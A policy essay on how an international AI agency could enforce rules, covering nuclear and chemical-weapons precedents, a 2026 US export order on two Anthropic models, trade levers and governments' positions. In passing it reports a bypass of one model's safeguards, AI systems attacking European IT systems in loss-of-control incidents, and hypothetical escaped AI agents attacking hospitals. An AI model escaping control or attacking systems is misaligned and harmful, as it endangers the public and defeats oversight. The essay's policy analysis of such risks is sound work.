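Both penalties depend on the company wanting to do business in Europe. The American company Clearview AI built a facial-recognition database from photos it scraped off the internet, and privacy authorities in four EU countries have fined it more than €90 million. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU, and the authorities have struggled to collect. An AI developer with no European assets could do the same. Withdrawal also does little if a model's weights are free to download, because the developer cannot delete other people's copies.

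### How the IAEA deals with a state

The IAEA's Statute sets out a process with more steps. Inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If a majority of the Board finds that the state has not complied, the Board calls on the state to correct the breach and informs the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can stop technical assistance and suspend a state's membership rights.

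Only the Security Council can oblige every UN member to impose sanctions. Nine of its 15 members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto the decision. Governments must then carry out the sanctions under their own laws, as the EU did with regulations that stopped European companies from supplying Iran's nuclear programme. An international finding therefore affects companies only through the kind of domestic law that the EU already has for AI.

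In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Akash Wasil (2024) traces this process in Iran and also discusses chemical weapons breaches involving Syria and Russia. Chemical weapons come under a different inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which also depends on the Security Council for serious penalties.

The process worked best with Iran, at least for a while. After inspectors investigated Iran's secret nuclear work, the IAEA's Board found the country non-compliant in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December. Under a 2015 deal, Iran cut back its programme and accepted much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the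 following year.

When Wasil wrote, other countries were still trying to save the deal. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran non-compliant. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% at the time of the first attack. That contains around 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten "significant quantities". Years of inspection had given governments an unusually precise account of the stockpile, but Iran stopped letting inspectors in, and by November 2025 the IAEA could no longer verify where the uranium was.

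The 2015 Iran nuclear deal's method of restoring sanctions deserves copying. Its drafters knew that Russia or China might veto new sanctions, so they arranged for the old ones to return automatically 30 days after a complaint unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could block that vote, but it could not stop the sanctions from returning. France, Germany and Britain complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China declared this invalid, so the mechanism overcame their vetoes but did not secure their cooperation.

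In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to bomb the country, Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals under OPCW supervision. It had not declared everything, and investigators later blamed its air force for further chemical attacks. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Syria began to cooperate properly only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government invited inspectors in, and the OPCW estimated that there could be more than 100 sites to examine.

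Syria also had a nuclear case, which Wasil does not discuss. In 2011 the IAEA's Board reported the country to the Security Council for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed four years earlier. With Russia and China opposed, the Council took no action.

**Russia.** The US government concluded in 2024 that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and it imposed sanctions. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, but Wasil notes that the OPCW had opened no official investigation into the allegations. In November 2024, the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained a riot-control gas that the treaty forbids in war. Its experts had gone there to assist Ukraine and had no mandate to say who used the gas. Even if they had named Russia, Russia could have vetoed any response by the Security Council.

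Inspectors in these cases often established facts that governments would otherwise have argued about for years. The penalties, however, depended on who the accused state's allies were. This would be a serious problem for an AI agency that copied the IAEA's procedure, because the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, could each veto sanctions against itself.

The European Commission can investigate and penalise a company without asking the UN Security Council, but it cannot make the American or Chinese government open a laboratory to inspectors, and it has little power over a model that its developer never offers in Europe. An international agency could make demands of those governments if they joined, but it would depend on its members to impose penalties.

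### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The two models share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available to selected organisations that used it to find flaws in software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known case of the US using export controls on a particular frontier model.

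Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government gave no details in writing, but the company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could find too. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

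In late June the US government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary described by DW. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The interruption was short but embarrassing for the EU, which had just been arranging access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. European governments, companies and research institutions lost their existing access without notice, The Next Web (2026) reported, and the White House told Britain there was "zero chance" of an exception. Virkkunen protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The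 French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that cutting off foreign users was becoming normal.

The episode is a good test of how much leverage the EU gets from controlling access to its market. Earlier in the year, when Anthropic had not yet given EU institutions access to Mythos, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office would "ensure to receive" it, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. That threat makes sense against a reluctant company. In June, though, the obstacle was an order from Anthropic's own government. The EU's most powerful sanction is to take a model off the European market, and Washington had just done that, so having the enforcement powers two months earlier would not have helped the EU.

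The United States' leverage was limited too. Its order also cut off American customers, and more than 100 American and allied security experts publicly asked it to relent. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did, so foreign customers had an alternative. If a government keeps using such orders, its companies will gradually lose foreign customers, and the orders will become less effective.

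### Market access, chips and public contracts

An agency might avoid the Security Council if its members agreed in advance to withhold something valuable from countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Trager and his co-authors suggest that members refuse to import goods made with AI from countries without a certificate. The German Marshall Fund proposes a coalition of allies that together control the essential parts of AI production and agree on safety requirements, access and export controls.

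Civil aviation already works partly this way. If the US aviation authority decides that another country supervises its airlines badly, those airlines cannot add flights to the United States. It downgraded Mexico in 2021 and restored its rating in 2023, after Mexico changed its aviation law. American inspectors did not need power over Mexican airlines inside Mexico, because the airlines wanted more American routes and could press their own government to act.

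The EU could apply the same approach to market access by admitting frontier models only from certified countries, which would give developers a reason to lobby for membership. But if the United States stayed out, the EU would be refusing the same models it was alarmed to lose in June. A gentler rule would admit models from uncertified countries after a full evaluation by the AI Office and give models from certified countries a shorter check. The threat would be weaker, but the EU could carry it out with much less harm to itself.

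Chip supply offers more leverage over states that want to build their own models. There is a nuclear precedent from 1992, when the main exporters agreed to sell reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons only if those countries accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. The exporters made an exception for India in 2008 under American pressure. For AI, the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Germany, Japan and South Korea also have important roles in the supply chain. Europe could not easily use this against the United States, since ASML's machines contain American parts and the leading chip designers are American. Imposing a similar condition on China would add little to the existing controls on the best chips, and would give Chinese firms another reason to build their own chips.

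**Public contracts** are easier to control, because governments can decide what they buy without closing the market to everyone else. In June 2026 the Commission proposed favouring European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, The Star reports. Requiring a certificate from an international agency could be fairer to foreign companies, because an American company could qualify if its government joined the agency. But less revenue would be at stake, and a developer that sells mostly to consumers might not care.

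### Trade law and retaliation

World trade rules limit all three conditions. A WTO member normally has to treat similar products and services from all other members alike, with exceptions for aims such as protecting life and health. In the closest precedent, the United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, because it had demanded essentially the same programme as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted a revised version that allowed programmes of comparable effectiveness.

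The case concerned goods, but the exceptions for services contain a similar test against arbitrary discrimination. The EU's position would therefore be easier to defend if it asked whether a country's safeguards worked as well as the agency's standard, instead of demanding membership. It should also let a developer from a non-member country prove that its own model is safe. Public contracts come under a separate WTO agreement, which protects American bidders for many contracts but not Chinese bidders, because China has not joined it. Export restrictions on chips raise similar questions, though governments usually defend them on national security grounds.

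Trade law is slow, and the WTO has had no working Appellate Body since 2019. Retaliation is the more immediate risk. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December his trade office named European firms, including Mistral and SAP, that might face new fees or restrictions. Since 2023 EU law has allowed countermeasures against economic coercion, but the EU's AI companies could lose access to chips they cannot yet replace. It would be harder to retaliate against many countries that adopted a condition together than against the EU alone.

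### Countries that cannot afford a regulator

Conditions on chip sales could also hurt countries that have done nothing dangerous. Kenya, for example, might want chips for a university data centre but have nobody qualified to inspect a frontier laboratory. If every buyer needed a certificate, rich countries would get chips while poorer ones would first have to build the required institutions. Governments that already suspect safety rules protect the leading companies would then have good evidence.

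This objection is much stronger against conditions on chips than against conditions on market access. Few poor countries have a developer trying to sell frontier models in Europe, so a rule limited to those models would rarely affect them. A chip rule could exempt small purchases. Training the Californian model from the earlier example would take about 90 days on 11,600 H100 chips, but almost three years on 1,000. Exempting purchases of up to 1,000 chips would cover many universities and hospitals. The agency would have to check that nobody was combining several small orders, and it would have to lower the limit as chips improved.

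Larger buyers would still need help to qualify. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, but gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits. Members added a fund in 1990 to pay for the change, and every country eventually joined. An AI agency could similarly train inspectors, lend evaluators and give new members a temporary certificate while they set up a regulator. The countries imposing the condition would have to pay for most of this. If they refused, other governments would have little reason to believe the condition's purpose was safety.

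## Which governments support an agency, and on what terms

Conditions on trade would work best if many governments imposed them together. So far, most supporters of an agency have agreed only to explore the idea. The September call is the clearest record of who they are, although counts of its signatories differ because it stayed open for signature. According to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined by 21 September, including two from Finland and von der Leyen, who leads no country. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. By 25 September, the Norwegian government's list had reached 26 countries plus von der Leyen, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026).

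Eight EU members signed at the launch: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. France followed on 23 September. That makes at least nine of the 27 members, and at most 14 if all the other later signatories were EU members. Italy and Poland had not signed.

The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland also includes Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, so support extends beyond Europe. But the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, had not signed by 25 September, and neither had Britain.

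### The EU's position through 2026

On 6 and 7 July, governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue. Roberto Viola, the Commission's top official for digital policy, spoke for the EU and all its member states. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he said the EU wanted to share its experience with its "uniform risk-based AI rules", and acknowledged that "we do not know everything". He warned of a race to the bottom and said recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness. He backed the UN's scientific panel but did not ask for an agency.

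Two weeks later OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the EU's language became more urgent. In her State of the Union address in September, von der Leyen called for pacing frontier model development and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The AI Act gives the Commission no power over the pace of development, so she was already asking for something beyond EU law when she signed the call a few days later.

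On 9 October, Virkkunen told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems. In November, however, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, she said that Brussels was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents like the Hugging Face hack are often international and likely to recur. It is hard to see why these incidents would need global rules if the Act were sufficient.

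The two remarks are more consistent if Virkkunen meant that the Commission has enough power over the companies responsible. That power would still not let it warn every other government or set containment rules for a laboratory with no European business. Even then, "sufficient" was too strong, because lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased models. Her confidence may also have been tactical. Her officials had held their enforcement powers for about ten weeks, and regulators rarely tell companies under questioning that the law may not apply to them.

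Most of the EU's statements therefore address different problems. The Act is meant to control what providers do in connection with the European market, while the diplomacy is about pace, shared warnings and laboratories elsewhere. The more important difference is whom the speakers represented. Viola spoke for all 27 governments in July, but at least 13 of them had not signed the September call by its fourth day. All the member states have agreed to share Europe's experience, but von der Leyen and somewhere between a third and a half of the governments support exploring an agency.

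### The United States and China

The US government sees no need for global controls on AI, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Earlier that month he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

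Serious arguments support this position. Most of the companies an agency would supervise are American, so countries with no frontier developer would write rules that place little burden on themselves. Foreign inspectors could also leak trade secrets or unpatched software flaws. But countries without a frontier developer still bear some of the risk. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November pointed out that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. A government whose hospitals are exposed to such attacks has a reasonable claim to know how American laboratories prevent them.

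Washington's domestic alternative is the accord that AI executives and Trump signed at the White House on 29 September. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the signatories called it "morally binding". The accord recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Ten days later, the president's AI task force partly filled that gap when it said that developers must report security incidents. The US government is therefore willing to tighten its own supervision if foreigners have no part in it.

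The United States has also been willing to talk to China. Concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Axios reported that the United States afterwards announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

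The Irish Times reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China has reasons to prefer the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council and can find many allies in the General Assembly. Its founding of WAICO in July does not necessarily conflict with this position, because a UN body could carry out inspections, which are not among WAICO's declared aims.

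China risks little by supporting UN oversight while American opposition blocks it. A better test of its support is whether Beijing would let outside evaluators examine a Chinese company's model before release. China has not signed the September call, which proposes such evaluations, even though the call's request to UN member states is close to what China says it wants. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two countries moved further apart for much of the year. Still, both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, so a common text is possible when it requires little of them.

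### Canada, Britain and the Paris declaration

Canada has done the most to build a coalition. According to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney about the plan that became the September call. Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, he was discussing AI rules with French President Emmanuel Macron. Carney's own proposal is the Technology Stability Board, which his government wants soon.

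On 9 November, in Paris, the coalition produced a second document, signed by companies as well as governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined by the following day, when the Dutch government published the text. The companies that signed included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI were not on either list.

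In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories promised to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", where the AI Act's reach is most uncertain. The governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale cross-border damage.

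They were much more cautious about institutions. On incident reporting, they recognised the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Dutch copy lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the same passage in the Canadian copy omits it. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration cannot be enforced, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. CeSIA is right, since no one can fine a company for breaking these promises. But OpenAI and Anthropic have now publicly accepted a shutdown duty for internal models, and a regulator could later hold them to the same standard in law.

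Britain signed in Paris but was not among the September signatories. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement himself, which may be easier if he has not joined one camp. On 30 November his office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, and the EU is a full member, so the Commission would take part in its own right. But because the group works by consensus, either the United States or China could reduce the compact to non-binding principles.

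Britain is also working with individual countries. On 12 November it signed a non-binding statement with Norway on joint model testing and international oversight, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers defence and computing power. Norway's government hopes to follow the statement with a more specific memorandum. Such agreements would give evaluators practice in sharing work across borders, though they would not create an agency.

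| Government | September call, by 25 September | Paris declaration, by 10 November | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Voluntary measures at home; direct talks with China |
| China | No | No | Oversight within the UN; its own cooperation organisation |
| Britain | No | Yes | A compact negotiated through the G20 |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | A Technology Stability Board |
| France | Yes | Yes | Joint commitments by governments and companies; discussion in the UN Security Council |
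| European Commission | Yes, through von der Leyen | No | Enforcing the AI Act; talks in the G7, G20 and UN |

### What smaller states want

Görgen complains that governments of the Global South are merely watching while American companies regulate themselves. If an escaped AI agent attacks a country such as Kenya, that country's government may have no legal means to question the developer. If no public authority collects reports, the government cannot even ask another regulator for a copy. Kenya signed the September call, which also includes a request to help countries that lack their own evaluators.

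Giving governments only a voice or only capacity would not be enough. A seat on an agency's board is of limited use to a government with nobody who can judge an evaluation report. Training and free access to test results would help, but on their own they would leave rich countries to decide which risks to test for. The Paris signatories offered more capacity than a voice. They want evaluation methods and results to be accessible to countries across different regions, and promised a public repository, but they did not propose a body in which those countries would vote.

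China has an advantage here because WAICO offers its members access to technology. If the Western-led coalition offers only inspections, many governments will find WAICO more attractive. Some could join both, provided neither organisation requires exclusive membership.

### The argument within Europe

The groups behind November's open letter want the EU to enforce the AI Act fully. A treaty could take years, but the Commission can already order an evaluation. So far it has mostly sent questions. Governments that negotiate with the EU will also want to know how it has used its existing powers. If the EU has never tested a model against the developer's wishes, it would have little experience to share on the hardest part of the job.

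But enforcement can do little about a model that its developer never brings to Europe, and the diplomatic opportunity may not last, because Britain will hold the G20 presidency only in 2027. The letter's signatories seem to recognise this, because they also want the EU to back Canada's board. Enforcement and diplomacy compete mainly for people. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small, and an international body would want to borrow some of the same specialists.

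Other Europeans worry that strict rules will hold back their companies if competitors elsewhere don't have to follow them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause key parts of the AI Act for two years. Compliance is a heavier burden for small developers. If the evaluations under Article 55 cost €5 million a year, that would be 1.7% of turnover for a company with sales of €300 million, but less than 0.02% for one with sales of €30 billion.

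The usual reply is that American and Chinese companies must meet the same duties to sell in Europe. This is a good answer for the European market, but elsewhere a rival could sell a model without the same tests. The November letter argues that enforcement and verification would benefit European companies. That is plausible for the many firms that buy AI models and would suffer from an attack, and perhaps for developers too small to fall under the strictest rules. It is less obvious for a European company trying to catch up at the frontier.

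The competitiveness argument supports some international commitments, though it is often used against such commitments. European developers would lose much of their disadvantage if the United States and China accepted the same testing rules, but the disadvantage could grow if only Europe and its partners did. Anyone worried about competitiveness should therefore welcome a global agreement and be much more careful about a regional one.

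People who think that only a global body can handle frontier risk argue that the danger crosses borders. Perspektif reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, has pointed to biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and lethal attacks by AI-controlled weapons. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can attack a hospital in Hamburg whether or not anyone sells the model in Germany. The EU can punish some of the companies responsible afterwards, but it cannot make every laboratory secure.

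A global body would probably still have to rely on national or EU authorities for enforcement. The Paris signatories accepted this when they wrote that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. Stubb's argument justifies starting negotiations now, but not waiting for them to finish before the Commission uses the AI Act.

### A universal UN body

A UN agency would give every government a seat, which suits smaller states, and China says it accepts the UN as the forum. American opposition is the main obstacle. According to the *Financial Times*, the EU hopes that Trump's losses in the November midterm elections will make agreement more likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would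 take time.

The United States may take a long time to join an agency, because the president negotiates treaties and two thirds of the Senate must approve them. Congress could require American companies to test their models, but Trump could veto the law. Before Trump's term ends in January 2029, a new Congress is therefore more likely to bring domestic rules that resemble the EU's than American membership of an agency.

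Governments could create a UN agency without the United States if the treaty does not let individual countries stop it from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, and it is still not in force because the United States and China signed it but never ratified it. The test-ban organisation has nevertheless built a worldwide monitoring network, which detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. AI evaluators could also begin technical work early, but they would learn less without the cooperation of the leading states, because they usually need developers to give them access, whereas a seismometer can detect a nuclear explosion from another country.

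Under such a treaty, the EU would use the AI Act to carry out common minimum rules. A text that nearly 200 governments could accept would probably be less detailed than EU law, so the Act's rules for models already on the market would change little. The Act would change more if the treaty covered training and unreleased models. The EU would also have less influence over the drafting than its experience might suggest, because only its member states have votes in the General Assembly and they do not yet agree about an agency.

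### A coalition without the United States or China

A coalition could start much sooner, and the Paris signatories have already agreed on much of its early work. It would also have some commercial influence, because few developers would want to lose all the customers in its member countries. The EU has about 450 million people, and Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and Norway would bring the total to more than 700 million, about twice the population of the United States.

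EU law would matter most on this path, because the AI Office can legally demand access to American models on the European market. Canadian and British experts could help design the tests, the AI Office could run them, and the results could go to every member that agreed to protect them. Members would need new laws to cover their companies' unreleased models, or would have to rely on voluntary promises like those made in Paris.

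The Commission was not among the Paris signatories, who committed to safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Inside the EU, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so France or Finland could not give the coalition supervisory powers over them. A coalition that wanted to use the AI Act would have to include the Commission.

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines shows what such a coalition can achieve and how it can weaken. More than 160 countries joined without the United States, China or Russia, and many destroyed their stockpiles. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia, which had never accepted the ban. European governments might likewise abandon limits on AI if they thought American or Chinese developers were using the time to get ahead. The coalition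 would be more stable if it concentrated on testing, containment and shared incident reports, which burden its members less than a limit on development.

### A US–China arrangement that Europe joins later

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the leading developers from the start, and would do the most to answer European worries about competitiveness. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of it to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other governments then negotiated changes, including a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The treaty opened for signature the following July, though France did not join until 1992.

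The same history shows the risk of joining late. The two superpowers wrote most of the treaty and exempted their own weapons. A US–China deal on AI might similarly exempt both countries' military programmes, or limit other states' access to the most capable models. So far, the "joint guardrails" from Shenzhen have no published content, and they may be little more than an emergency hotline.

EU law would have the least influence on the text of a deal between the two governments, but would still determine what companies may sell in Europe. If the governments agreed to accept each other's safety tests, the AI Office could use the results and still do its own evaluation. If they set up a channel for reporting incidents, the EU could ask to join and offer the reports it receives from providers. Full membership might require new EU rules on training and unreleased models, as it would under a UN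 treaty.

Europe's market and ASML's chip-making machines would give it some bargaining power, and it would have more if its regulators had information that Washington and Beijing lacked. A record of competent evaluations, whether under the AI Act or in a coalition with Canada and Britain, would therefore be useful even if the two largest AI powers eventually wrote the main agreement themselves.
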